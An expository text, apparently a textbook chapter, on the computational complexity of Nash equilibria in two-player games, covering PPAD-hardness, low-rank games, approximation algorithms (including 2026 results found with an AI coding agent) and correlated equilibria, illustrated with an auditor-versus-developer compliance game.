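The conversion from games to End-of-Line uses the Lemke–Howson algorithm. As before, one chosen label may be missing. Each point is a pair of corners that has all the other labels, written as a string of bits. Strings that don't describe such a pair have no arrows. S and P each carry out one pivot in polynomial time, and the sign of a determinant fixes which of the two possible pivots leads forward. The known start is the artificial equilibrium, and every other end of a line is a real equilibrium. In the audit example, allowing "skip 1" to be missing gives a line of seven points. For degenerate games, the lexicographic method breaks ties.

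This shows that finding an equilibrium is no harder than End-of-Line. Proving that it is no easier is much more difficult, because the proof has to turn two arbitrary circuits into a pair of payoff tables for which *any* equilibrium can be used to find the end of a line. It does this through several intermediate problems.

### Painting the lines on a grid

Nash proved his theorem with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous function from a solid square (or a cube of any dimension) to itself leaves at least one point where it is. The first stage of the hardness proof turns End-of-Line into a colouring version of Brouwer's theorem.

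In one dimension the problem is easy. Colour each whole number from 0 to N red or black, with 0 red and N black. Some pair of neighbouring numbers must have different colours, and we can find one by checking the middle number, keeping the half whose ends have different colours, and repeating.

The two-dimensional version has three colours. The left edge of the grid is red, the rest of the bottom edge is yellow, and the rest of the boundary is black. However we colour the interior, some unit square has all three colours at its corners. To see why, suppose we enter the grid at the bottom left, where red and yellow meet, and keep walking with red on one side and yellow on the other. Red and yellow meet nowhere else on the boundary, so the path can't leave the grid and has to end at a square that also touches black. Repeated halving doesn't find this square.

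We can paint an End-of-Line instance on such a grid. The background is black, and each line of arrows becomes a thin strip that is red along one side and yellow along the other, so the three colours meet only where a strip ends. In Goldberg's layout, each point gets a short segment near the bottom edge, and each arrow gets a bridge that goes up, across and down. The height of the bridge encodes both of its endpoints, so no two horizontal parts overlap. We can find the colour of any spot on the grid by running S and P on only a few points.

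Bridges may still cross. In the two-bit instance, the segments lie in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, and the bridge from 11 back to 10 crosses the one from 01 to 11. Three colours would meet at the crossing and create a false solution. Reconnecting the strips there so that they turn away from each other prevents this. It changes where the strips lead but creates no new ends, and any end is a valid answer.

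### From colours to arithmetic

The next stage replaces the colours with a continuous function f. Each colour sets the direction in which f moves a point, away from the edge of that colour. Where two colours meet, f averages the two directions, which never gives zero. The directions can cancel only where all three colours meet, so finding a fixed point of f also finds the end of a line.

An arithmetic circuit then computes f with gates that add, subtract, multiply by a constant, compare numbers and apply logical operations. The circuit's outputs feed back into its inputs. If the numbers assigned to the gates satisfy every gate at once, they describe a fixed point of f.

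The comparison gate is unreliable when its inputs are almost equal, because a continuous function can't jump from 0 to 1. Both research groups that worked on the proof dealt with this by computing f at a small cluster of points and averaging the results, which reduces the effect of a few bad ones.

### Making gates out of payoffs

To encode arithmetic in a game, Chen and colleagues start from a zero-sum game in which each player has 2K strategies, arranged in K pairs, with one pair for each number in the circuit. The row player wins a large amount M from the column player if both choose from the same pair. In equilibrium, each player therefore chooses each pair with probability 1/K, but can divide that probability between the pair's two strategies in any way. The row player's division can therefore store a number, so the value of pair v is defined as the probability, between 0 and 1/K, that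 the row player chooses the first strategy in that pair.

Small extra payoffs then make the values obey the gates. Suppose a gate should set the value of pair 3 to the sum of the values of pairs 1 and 2. It needs these additions to the payoff tables:

- The column player's first strategy in pair 3 earns an extra 1 when the row player uses its first strategy in pair 1 or pair 2.
- The column player's second strategy in pair 3 earns an extra 1 when the row player uses its first strategy in pair 3.
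- Within pair 3, the row player earns an extra 1 for matching the column player, first with first or second with second.

Let K = 10, and let pairs 1 and 2 have values 0.02 and 0.05. If pair 3 had value 0.09, the column player's second strategy there would earn more than its first (0.09 against 0.07), so the column player would use only the second. The row player would match it, and the value of pair 3 would be 0, not 0.09. If pair 3 had value 0.04, the column player would use only its first strategy, the row player would match that, and the value would rise to the maximum of 0.1. The only consistent value is 0.07, which makes the column player indifferent between its two strategies. It can then split its probability evenly between them, which makes the row player indifferent too.

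The other gates work similarly. Each gate changes only the payoffs in the rows and columns of its own output pair, so the gates don't interfere with one another. The extra payoffs are all at most 1, while M is 2K³, so every pair's total probability stays within 1/K³ of 1/K. Any equilibrium of the finished game therefore contains an approximate solution of the whole circuit, from which we can compute a fixed point and then the end of a line.

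### Down to two players

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou were the first to build games that simulate circuits in this way. They used many players, each with two strategies and a few neighbours who affect its payoff, and then showed how four players could replace them all. Two further papers soon reduced the number to three.

The remaining step looked doubtful, since two-player games have special properties. A two-player game with rational payoffs always has some equilibrium with rational probabilities, while a three-player game may have only irrational equilibria. The earlier circuits also contained gates that multiply two computed numbers. A player with two opponents can have an expected payoff that contains the product of their probabilities, but with one opponent it is a weighted sum of that opponent's probabilities. Chen and Deng found a way to do without these gates, so two players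 were enough.

Later proofs are simpler. *A direct reduction of PPAD Lemke-verified linear complementarity problems to bimatrix games* (Adler and Verma, 2013) starts from a linear complementarity problem instead of a circuit. If Lemke's algorithm shows that the problem belongs to PPAD, it can almost always be converted directly into a symmetric game whose symmetric equilibria correspond one-to-one to the possible ends of Lemke's paths. Software that finds equilibria of games can therefore solve these linear complementarity problems too.

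### What the theorem rules out

Finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless every problem in PPAD has one. Chen and colleagues also show that several natural relaxations of the problem don't make it easier.

*High accuracy.* For every constant c > 0, finding an n⁻ᶜ-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, where n is the number of strategies per player. With c = 1, the error is 0.01 for n = 100 and 0.001 for n = 1,000. So unless PPAD is contained in P, two-player games have no fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, which would find an ε-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε. The result doesn't cover a fixed error such as 0.1, for which Rubinstein later proved a weaker kind of lower bound.

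The proof of this result needed a different grid because a two-dimensional grid has exponentially many cells along each side, so a tiny error in a coordinate can put a point in the wrong cell. Chen and colleagues repeatedly fold the grid into more dimensions until each side has only eight grid points. The cells are then wide enough that even a fairly rough solution identifies the right one.

Finding slightly more than the first log₂ n binary digits of each probability in an exact equilibrium is already as hard as finding the whole equilibrium. For n = 1,000, this means about three decimal digits of each probability.

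*Random noise.* Smoothed analysis tests whether hard games are rare exceptions that a small change in the payoffs would make easy. An adversary picks the worst possible payoff tables with entries between −1 and 1, and then every entry changes by a small random amount of typical size σ. An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if its expected running time is at most polynomial in n and 1/σ, whichever tables the adversary picks. Spielman and Teng proved that one version of the simplex algorithm has this property, which helps explain why it is fast in practice despite its exponential worst case.

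No algorithm for two-player games, including Lemke–Howson, has polynomial smoothed complexity unless PPAD is contained in RP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time. Adding noise to the payoffs turns an exact algorithm into an approximate one for the original game. If each payoff changes by at most σ, an exact equilibrium of the noisy game leaves each player a regret of at most 2σ in the original. An algorithm that was fast on noisy games could therefore find approximate equilibria of every game in time polynomial in n and 1/ε, which the result on high accuracy rules out.

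Bárány, Vempala and Vetta showed, however, that when all the payoffs are random, a game usually has an equilibrium in which each player uses two strategies, and that a search through small supports finds it in polynomial time. This agrees with the tests of Porter and colleagues, whose search solved every such game they tried.

The problem remains PPAD-complete if every payoff is 0 or 1, and also if each row and column has at most ten nonzero entries. So an analyst can't avoid the difficulty by recording only whether each attack succeeded and whether each defence was acceptable.

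### How strong is this evidence?

PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of hardness than NP-completeness. If P equals NP, every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm, but all of them could have one even if P and NP differ. Goldberg conceded in 2011 that it was "a fair criticism" that thousands of problems were known to be NP-complete but only a handful were known to be PPAD-complete.

There is some independent evidence, though. An algorithm that can run the circuits of an End-of-Line instance but can't look inside them needs exponentially many runs in the worst case, so a fast algorithm would have to exploit how the circuits are built. Roughgarden also cites a series of papers that derive the hardness of PPAD from strong assumptions in cryptography. But as of his 2019 revision, nobody had shown that if NP contains problems that are hard on average, PPAD does too.

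These results describe how running time grows with n for the hardest games. They don't show whether a particular game with 50 strategies per player is hard or how long it would take to solve.

### Questions an auditor would ask

An auditor may care more about whether a certain kind of equilibrium exists than about finding just any equilibrium. For example, the auditor may ask whether there is one in which the developer complies at least 90% of the time, or one in which the auditor's payoff reaches some target. Such an equilibrium may not exist, so the argument against NP-completeness does not apply to these questions. Gilboa and Zemel, and later Conitzer and Sandholm, proved that many of them are NP-hard, including whether some equilibrium gives a player at least a certain payoff.

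A constructed game shows why the compliance question is hard. The developer can comply by choosing one of several test plans, and the auditor chooses one of several inspection methods. Some plans and methods are compatible, and a table lists which. Each side also has other options:

| Choices | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| a plan and a compatible method | 1 for each side |
| a plan and an incompatible method | 0 for each side |
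| one side bets on the other's exact plan or method, correctly | k for the side that bets, −k for the other |
| a wrong bet, or bets by both sides | 0 for each side |
| one side walks away | 1 for that side, 0 for the other (1 each if both do) |

The game always has an equilibrium in which both sides walk away. Does it also have one in which the developer always complies?

In such an equilibrium, each side must earn at least 1, since it could get that by walking away. The payoffs must therefore total at least 2 on average. As long as the developer doesn't walk away, the payoffs total 2 if the plan and method are compatible and less otherwise. So every plan the developer might draw must be compatible with every method the auditor might draw, and each side earns exactly 1. If the developer used one of its plans with probability above 1/k, the auditor could earn more than 1 by betting on that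 plan, and the same goes for the auditor's methods. Each side must therefore mix at least k options.

Such an equilibrium can exist only if the table contains k plans and k methods that are all compatible with one another. If it does, choosing uniformly among them is an equilibrium. Deciding whether a table contains such a block is NP-complete, so deciding whether full compliance is possible is NP-hard. The auditor's general question, which allows any required probability of compliance, includes this case and is at least as hard.

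The problem is hard because a game can have many equilibria. If a game has only one, finding it answers the question. In the audit example's only equilibrium, the developer complies a quarter of the time. In a zero-sum game, the optimal strategies are the solutions of a linear program, so a second linear program can find the optimal strategy with the most compliance.

### Games that are almost zero-sum

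Most games that arise in practice have more structure than a simulated circuit. In 2005, Kannan and Theobald introduced one measure of this structure, the rank of the game, which is the rank of the matrix A + B. A zero-sum game has rank 0, because every entry of A + B is zero. A game has rank 1 if the entries of A + B aren't all zero and the entry in row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ, the product of one number for the row and one for the column. More generally, the rank is the smallest number of rank-1 matrices that add up to A + B.

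Adsul and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for rank-1 games in 2011. *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (Mehta, 2014) proves that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-hard for games of rank 3 or more, and leaves rank 2 open.

As written, the audit example has rank 3, the highest possible for a three-by-three game, but we can rescale a player's payoffs without changing the equilibria. Because neither player controls the other's choice, we can also add a constant to the developer's payoffs in a single column or to the auditor's in a single row, as we did for the filter that blocks legitimate requests.

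Multiply the auditor's payoffs by 4, then add 0, 6 and 15 to its three rows. Finally, add 4 to the developer's payoffs in both audit columns. The result is:

| | no audit | audit 1 | audit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| comply | 0, 0 | 4, −4 | 4, −4 |
| skip 1 | 2, −2 | −2, 2 | 6, −6 |
| skip 2 | 1, −1 | 5, −5 | 3, 11 |

The two players' payoffs add up to zero in every cell except the last, where they add up to 14. The matrix of these sums has only one nonzero entry, so it has rank 1, and the audit example is equivalent to a rank-1 game.

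The 14 comes from the two sides' different stakes in detection. With the factor of 4, the stakes are 8 each in area 1, but in area 2 the auditor's stake is 16 and the developer's is 2.

### Solving a rank-1 game

In a rank-1 game, finding an equilibrium reduces to finding one number. In the audit example, let λ be a guess at the probability that the developer skips area 2. The surplus of 14 is worth 14λ to the auditor, on average, whenever it audits area 2. We can therefore replace the surplus with a flat bonus of 14λ for auditing area 2, and subtract the same amount from the developer's payoffs in that column, which doesn't affect its choices. The game is now zero-sum, and a linear program solves it. If the developer's optimal strategy skips area 2 with probability λ, we have an equilibrium of the original game.

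| Guess λ | Developer's optimal strategy (comply, skip 1, skip 2) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1/8, 7/8, 0) | guess too high |
| 1/4 | (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | guess correct |

The next guess is always the midpoint of the remaining interval, as in the one-dimensional colouring problem. In a larger game the search may approach the right number without reaching it, but once it is close enough to identify the supports, solving linear equations gives the exact equilibrium.

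A rank-2 game has two unknown numbers, and repeated halving doesn't extend to two dimensions. Mehta's hardness proof also depends on the difference between one and two dimensions. It starts from the three-colour grid and writes the continuous function with additions, multiplications by constants and gates that take the maximum of two numbers. The condition z = max(L, R) means that z ≥ L, z ≥ R and (z − L)(z − R) = 0, which is a complementarity condition like those in the previous section. The proof can therefore turn the function into a linear complementarity problem and then into a game. A problem in k dimensions becomes a game of rank k + 1, so the two-dimensional grid gives rank 3. A one-dimensional problem would give rank 2, but one-dimensional problems are easy, so this construction doesn't show whether rank-2 games are hard.

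Low rank still helps when an approximate answer is enough. Kannan and Theobald's algorithm finds an ε-approximate equilibrium of a rank-k game in time proportional to (L/ε)ᵏ times a polynomial in n, where L is the number of bits in the payoff tables. For any fixed k, this is a fully polynomial approximation scheme. The games in Chen and colleagues' result have a rank that grows with n, so the two results are consistent. At rank 3, though, halving the error takes about eight times as long.

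Rank measures conflict differently from the correlation between the two players' payoffs. One very large mismatch in a single cell leaves the rank at 1, while tiny independent mismatches in every cell usually give the highest possible rank. The games with a correlation of −0.9 that neither method solved in the tests of Porter and colleagues were of the second kind, and games whose payoffs an analyst measures separately for each side will tend to be too.

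Audits with more areas fall between these cases. Suppose the developer can skip at most one of m areas and the auditor can check at most one, with the same kinds of payoffs as before. The same steps cancel everything except one entry per area, and we can choose the multiplier to remove at least one of these, so the rank is at most m − 1 and can reach 3 with four areas. But Mehta's theorem implies only that some rank-3 games are hard, and a table with one surplus entry per area has far more structure than the games in her proof.

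## How good an answer can be computed quickly?

The hardness results so far do not rule out a fast approximate method whose error stays fixed as the game grows. We still need to know how small an ε a fast algorithm can guarantee for every game, and whether an answer with that ε is useful. Payoffs still lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

### Sampling from an equilibrium

Suppose we already had an exact equilibrium (x, y) of a game with n strategies per player. We draw k rows at random from x and k columns from y, allowing repeats, and each player then chooses uniformly from its own draws. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in *Playing Large Games Using Simple Strategies* (2003) that if k is large enough, these new strategies can form an ε-approximate equilibrium.

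To see why, let u be the row player's payoff in the exact equilibrium. Against y, no row earns more than u, and every row in the support of x earns exactly u. Against the sampled columns, a row earns the average of k independent draws, whose expected value is the row's payoff against y. By Hoeffding's inequality, this average differs from its expected value by ε/2 or more with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2).

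If no row misses, every row earns at most u + ε/2 against the sampled columns. Every sampled row comes from the support of x, so it earns at least u − ε/2. The row player's regret is then at most ε, and the same argument covers the column player. The chance that any of the 2n rows and columns misses is at most 4n × e^(−kε²/2), which is below 1 when k > 2 ln(4n)/ε², so at least one pair of samples has no misses.

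We can find such a pair without knowing the exact equilibrium by trying every pair of lists of length k and computing both players' regrets. Each player has at most nᵏ lists, so the search takes n^(O(log n/ε²)) steps, which is quasi-polynomial for a fixed ε.

The constants in these bounds matter a lot. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's bound is k ≥ 12 ln n/ε². For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 5,527 draws from 100 strategies. The slightly tighter bound above still requires 1,199. With 1,199 draws, each player has about 10¹⁵⁰ possible samples, even ignoring order, while exact support enumeration would go through only about 10⁵⁹ pairs of supports. At ε = 0.1, the tighter bound doesn't fall below n until the game has about 1,800 strategies per player, and the search is already infeasible for much smaller games.

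The theorem is more useful for showing how simple a good strategy can be. An auditor with a million possible inspection plans never needs to randomise over more than 3,041 of them if ε = 0.1 is good enough. The sampled pair of strategies also gives each player a payoff within ε/2 of what it earns in the exact equilibrium. The same search can therefore find, in quasi-polynomial time, an approximate equilibrium that is nearly as good for the auditor as its best exact one. Finding that best exact equilibrium is NP-hard.

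### Three lines for ε = 1/2

If ε = 1/2 is acceptable, there is almost nothing to compute. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou published this algorithm in 2006:

1. Pick any row i, and let column j be a best response to it.
2. Let row k be a best response to column j.
3. The row player uses i and k with probability 1/2 each, and the column player uses j.

The row player uses k half the time, which is optimal, and i the other half, when it loses at most 1 compared with its best choice. The column player's choice is optimal when the row player uses i and loses at most 1 when the row player uses k. Each player's regret is therefore at most 1/2.

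Suppose we start with "comply" in the audit example. The auditor's best response is to stay away, and the developer's best response to that is to skip area 1. The result is a developer who skips area 1 half the time and an auditor who never audits. The auditor has no regret, since auditing area 1 would also give it −1. The developer earns 1 but could earn 2, a regret of 0.125 on the common scale. Starting from "skip 1" gives an exploitability of 0.4375, and starting from "skip 2" gives 0.1875. Choosing each action with probability 1/3 did better than all three, at 0.067, but this approach has no comparable guarantee for other games.

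No algorithm that uses so few strategies can guarantee a regret below 1/2. In one game that shows why, both players choose a number from 0 to 6. Each number i beats i − 1, i − 2 and i − 4, counting in a circle. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0, and each gets 1/2 if they tie. For any two numbers, some third number beats both. So if neither player uses more than two numbers, each could earn 1 by switching. Their payoffs add up to 1, so one of them earns at most 1/2 and has a regret of at least 1/2. Feder, Nazerzadeh and Saberi showed in 2007 that in larger games with this property, any better guarantee requires supports that grow with log n.

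### From 1/2 to 1/3

The next algorithms to improve the approximation therefore needed strategies with larger supports, which they computed with linear programs. In 2007 Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou reached (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. Bosse, Byrka and Markakis then found a simple way to get the same approximation.

One algorithm starts by solving the zero-sum game in which the row player's payoffs are A − B, which gives optimal strategies x and y. Let g be the larger of the two players' regrets when they play x and y in the original game, and suppose it is the row player's. If g is at most 0.382, the algorithm stops and returns x and y. Otherwise, it replaces x with r, the row player's best response to y. This switch raises the row player's payoff by g in the original game but cannot raise it in the zero-sum game, so it must raise the column player's payoff by at least g. The column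 player therefore earns at least g when r is played against y, and its regret is at most 1 − g.

The row player now uses r, and the column player uses its best response to r with probability t and y otherwise. The row player's regret is at most t, and the column player's is at most (1 − t)(1 − g). These bounds are equal when t = (1 − g)/(2 − g), which is 0.382 when g = 0.382 and smaller when g is larger.

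On the audit example, with both payoff tables rescaled, the first step is enough. The developer skips area 1 with probability 3/7 and area 2 with probability 4/7, and the auditor always audits, choosing area 2 about two thirds of the time. These strategies have an exploitability of 0.09.

Bosse, Byrka and Markakis refined this method to reach 0.364. Tsaknakis and Spirakis took a different approach in 2008. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusts a pair of strategies to lower its exploitability, using a linear program to choose the direction of each change. It stops at a stationary pair, from which no small change in the two strategies lowers the exploitability at a positive rate.

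A stationary pair may still have large regrets. But the dual of the linear program that shows there is no descent direction also gives each player a second strategy. Tsaknakis and Spirakis compared the stationary pair with several combinations of these strategies and proved that, for any δ > 0, the best of them has an exploitability of at most 0.3393 + δ. The running time grows polynomially in 1/δ.

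Nobody improved on that result for fifteen years, until Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reached 1/3 + δ by adding one more candidate, a best response to an equal mixture of the opponent's two strategies. Researchers have found games on which these two algorithms do no better than their guarantees, so a better analysis of the same algorithms couldn't improve those guarantees.

### Below 1/3, with an AI coding agent

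In October 2026, two preprints lowered the guarantee below 1/3. Li and Li give an algorithm that guarantees about 0.30954 + δ for all two-player games. It starts with the same downhill walk, then relies heavily on an operation called SimpleMixing, which fixes one player's strategy and finds the opponent's strategy that minimizes the larger of the two players' regrets. A best response minimizes only the regret of the player who makes it.

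We can run SimpleMixing by hand on the audit example. Suppose the developer always complies. The auditor's best response is to stay away, but that leaves the developer with a regret of 0.25. If the auditor instead checks area 1 with probability 0.175 and area 2 with probability 0.2, both players have a regret of 0.075. Any other auditing policy leaves at least one player with a regret of 0.075 or more.

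SimpleMixing is a linear program, so it also has a dual solution, which supplies a new strategy for the player whose strategy was fixed. The full algorithm is:

1. Walk downhill to a stationary pair, which also gives each player a second strategy.
2. Apply SimpleMixing to each player's second strategy. This gives two candidate pairs and one new strategy per player.
3. Apply SimpleMixing to the two new strategies, for two more candidates.
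4. Search all mixtures of each player's stationary and second strategies for the pair with the lowest exploitability, up to a small error. This is the fifth candidate.
5. Return the best of the five.

Li and Li used OpenAI Codex, an AI coding agent, to look for the algorithm. They report that Codex proposed and refined candidate algorithms, worked out the properties of each building block, and developed the proof. The approach follows LegoNE, their earlier framework for assembling such algorithms from standard building blocks and using a computer to bound the worst case.

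The proof assumes that the algorithm fails, meaning that all five candidates have an exploitability above some threshold r. Each linear program then implies inequalities between payoffs. Combining these inequalities eliminates the strategies and payoffs, leaving only five numbers between 0 and 1, however large the game is. The proof then shows that no five such numbers satisfy all the inequalities when r is above 0.30954.

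Computer algebra builds some of these inequalities, and exact machine checks confirm the algebra and the signs of the polynomials involved. Li and Li have published the checkers with instructions for rerunning them. A reader can therefore test the calculations without trusting Codex, but still has to confirm that the inequalities follow from the algorithm.

The project began with an email about another preprint by Davit Gondauri that claims a guarantee of 1/3 − 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The new record may not last long either, since *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (Tang, Ding and Fang, 2026) already cites a guarantee of about 0.30919.

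### A better guarantee for symmetric games

Jaillet and Farina reach 1 − 1/√2 + δ, or about 0.293, for symmetric games, where both players have the same strategies and the same payoffs. An example is two similar labs choosing how thoroughly to test their models. The algorithm finds one mixed strategy for both players to use by solving only zero-sum games.

In the first of these games, one player picks two strategies, i and j, and the other picks one, k. The first player receives what i earns against k minus what k earns against j. Let v be the value of this game.

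The second player's optimal mixture is a v-approximate equilibrium of the original game when both players use it. That is good if v is small. If v is large, look instead at the first player's optimal mixture, and let a and b be the distributions of its two picks. For every k, a earns at least v more against k than k earns against b. Averaging over k drawn from a, then over k drawn from b, gives

(a against a) ≥ (a against b) + v ≥ (b against b) + 2v ≥ 2v.

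No strategy earns more than 1, so if both players use a, their regret is at most 1 − 2v. Since v and 1 − 2v can't both exceed 1/3, the better of the two answers has regret of at most 1/3.

This only matches the old record, so Jaillet and Farina adjust the strategy *a* to beat it. They collect the strategies that are nearly best responses to *a* and solve a zero-sum game restricted to those strategies. Either the row player's solution is good enough to return as the answer, or the column player's solution is a mixture against which none of the collected strategies earns much. In the second case, blending a little of that mixture into *a* lowers the regret. One adjustment gives a guarantee of 0.323, at most 13 give exactly 0.3, and more adjustments approach 0.293.

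An audit isn't symmetric, and neither is a contest between attacks and defences, so the better guarantee doesn't apply to them directly.

| Guaranteed ε | Year | Main tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2006 | mixing a few pure strategies |
| 0.5 | 2006 | two best responses |
| 0.382 | 2007 | sampling and linear programs |
| 0.364 | 2010 | a zero-sum game, then corrections |
| 0.3393 + δ | 2008 | downhill walk |
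| 1/3 + δ | 2023 | downhill walk with one more candidate |
| 0.30954 + δ | 2026 (preprint) | downhill walk and SimpleMixing |
| 0.293 + δ, symmetric games only | 2026 (preprint) | repeated zero-sum games |

### How low could the guarantee go?

The ε that fast algorithms can guarantee probably can't be brought down to zero. Aviad Rubinstein proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2016) that, under a certain assumption, there is some constant ε for which every algorithm needs about n^(log n) steps on the hardest games. This matches the running time of the sampling search, apart from lower-order terms in the exponent, so for small enough ε no algorithm is dramatically faster. The theorem doesn't cover larger constants, and nobody knows where between Rubinstein's constant and 0.309 the problem becomes easy.

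The assumption is the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, or PPAD-ETH. It concerns End-of-Line, the problem of finding the end of a path described by two circuits. Under the hypothesis, if the circuits have total size m, solving the problem takes about 2ᵐ steps in the worst case, though the exponent may be smaller by a factor polynomial in log m. Rubinstein converts an End-of-Line instance of this size into a game with roughly n = 2^√m strategies. Then m is about (log₂ n)², so 2ᵐ steps is about n^(log₂ n) steps.

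Approximate equilibria are harder to compute with more players. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, show under the same assumption that for every ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players at which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time.

### Has an AI refuted the assumption?

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a preprint titled *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. ETH, on which PPAD-ETH is modelled, is the hypothesis that 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas with at most three variables per clause, takes exponential time. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI says that an internal model found an algorithm that counts the solutions of such formulas in subexponential time. Anthropic published a separate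 refutation hours later, credited to Claude.

Both proofs come with files for Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but it would still refute ETH. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed ETH, and Ryan Williams of MIT are leading a group that is reviewing OpenAI's proof. At the time of these reports, no one independent of OpenAI had confirmed it. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider expects the proof to survive, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), but he says people still have to check that the statement proved in Lean is the one the paper claims.

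Disproving ETH would not necessarily undermine Rubinstein's result, which assumes PPAD-ETH. The two hypotheses concern different problems, but they are related. We can write "v is the end of a line" as a 3-SAT formula with roughly one variable per gate of the circuits, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT also gives a faster algorithm for End-of-Line, and a large enough speedup would refute PPAD-ETH. Deng and colleagues note that the claimed algorithms shrink the exponent only by a factor polynomial in its logarithm, which PPAD-ETH already allows. So the claims, even if correct, don't directly contradict PPAD-ETH.

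They do make it look less safe, because a further improvement might disprove it. Even then, a weaker lower bound could still hold. If End-of-Line needed only 2^(m^0.9) steps, Rubinstein's conversion would imply that games need about n^((log n)^0.8) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial.

Another OpenAI manuscript claims to prove the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which says that the circuits with feedback used in the hardness proofs stay hard to solve even if a small share of their gates may fail. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) write in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* that they know of no independent verification of the proof. Rubinstein's theorem doesn't rely on this conjecture.

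### What an approximate equilibrium allows

In the audit example, "comply, never audit" has an exploitability of 0.25, which is well below the best guarantee for general games. A regulator who read only "approximate equilibrium, ε = 0.25" might conclude that audits are unnecessary, even though a developer that nobody audits gains 2 by skipping area 1.

Even with a smaller ε, an approximate equilibrium can be a poor guide to how often developers comply. The developer always complies in the pair of strategies that SimpleMixing produced, which has ε = 0.075, but complies only a quarter of the time in the exact equilibrium.

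A larger penalty can make the scaling even more misleading. Suppose a developer caught skipping area 1 loses 98 instead of 6. Its payoffs now range over 100 points, so the 2 points it gains from cheating when the auditor is absent become only 0.02 on the common scale. "Comply, never audit" is now a 0.02-approximate equilibrium because of a penalty that never applies when there is no audit. An analyst should therefore report each player's regret in the original units.

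These guarantees are for the worst possible game, and the algorithms usually do much better. Fearnley, Igwe and Savani tested approximation methods in 2015 on games with up to 2,000 strategies per player, and found that good approximate equilibria are easy to find in many standard test games. One pass through the payoff tables is enough to compute the actual exploitability of any pair of strategies, however it was found, and this is a better measure of the pair's quality than the guarantee.

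### Well-supported equilibria

An ordinary approximate equilibrium limits only a player's average loss, so the player may occasionally choose an action much worse than its best response. If the auditor always checks area 1, the developer's best response is to skip area 2, for a payoff of 1. A developer who does this 95% of the time and skips area 1 the other 5% has a regret of only 0.35, or 0.044 on the common scale. But each time it skips area 1, it gets −6, which is 7 less than it would have got by skipping area 2.

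An *ε-well-supported* equilibrium relaxes the best-response condition by requiring only that every pure strategy a player uses with positive probability earn within ε of the best response. The uniform strategies in the audit example are a 0.067-approximate equilibrium but only a 0.133-well-supported one, because auditing area 1 earns the auditor 2/3 less than auditing area 2. The two notions are the same when both players use pure strategies.

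The guarantees are weaker for this stricter notion. Jaillet and Farina list successive guarantees of 2/3, 0.6608 and 0.6528, and Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reached 1/2 + δ in 2023. On the developer's original scale, 1/2 equals 4 points, twice what the developer can gain by cheating when the auditor is absent. But the sampling argument applies unchanged, because it bounds the payoff of every sampled row.

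We can also turn a very accurate ordinary approximation into a well-supported one. If a player's regret is at most ε²/8, the player uses strategies that fall short of the best response by more than ε/2 with a total probability of at most ε/4. Both players stop using such strategies and move the probability to their best responses. This changes the payoff of each of the opponent's strategies by at most ε/4, so the gap between the payoffs of two strategies grows by at most ε/2, and no remaining strategy falls short by more than ε. The ordinary approximation must be much more accurate than the result. For example, to get a 0.1-well-supported equilibrium this way, we need an ordinary one in which each player's regret is at most 0.00125.

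### Correlated equilibrium

Much of the difficulty comes from requiring the players to randomise independently. In 1974 Robert Aumann proposed a solution concept without this requirement. A mediator draws a cell of the payoff table from a distribution that both players know, and privately recommends to each player its own action in that cell. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if neither player can gain by disobeying its recommendation, given what that recommendation reveals about the other player's.

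Let pᵢⱼ be the probability of the cell in row i and column j. A row player who is told to use row i has no reason to switch to row h if

Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(aᵢⱼ − aₕⱼ) ≥ 0.

The column player's conditions are similar. All of the conditions are linear in the probabilities, so a linear program can find an exact correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. A Nash equilibrium also requires every pᵢⱼ to be a product xᵢyⱼ, which is not linear. With 100 strategies per player, the linear program has 10,000 variables and 19,800 of these inequalities. It always has a solution, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated one. It can also find the correlated equilibrium that is best for the auditor, or the one with the most compliance.

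Correlation helps when the players have something to coordinate. Suppose two labs each decide whether to release a model now or wait. If both wait, each receives 6. If one releases, it receives 7 and the other 2, and if both release, neither receives anything. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each waits with probability 2/3 and earns about 4.67. Half the time, a mediator could tell both labs to wait, and the other half, it could tell one to release and the other to wait, choosing each lab equally often. A lab told to wait expects the other to wait with probability 2/3, so it earns about 4.67 whether it obeys or not. A lab told to release earns 7, more than the 6 it would get by waiting. On average, each lab earns 5.25.

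A mediator changes nothing in the audit example. The linear program has nine variables and twelve inequalities, and its only solution is the Nash equilibrium we already know. Each player would use any hint about what the other will do, so neither player's recommendation can reveal anything about the other's.

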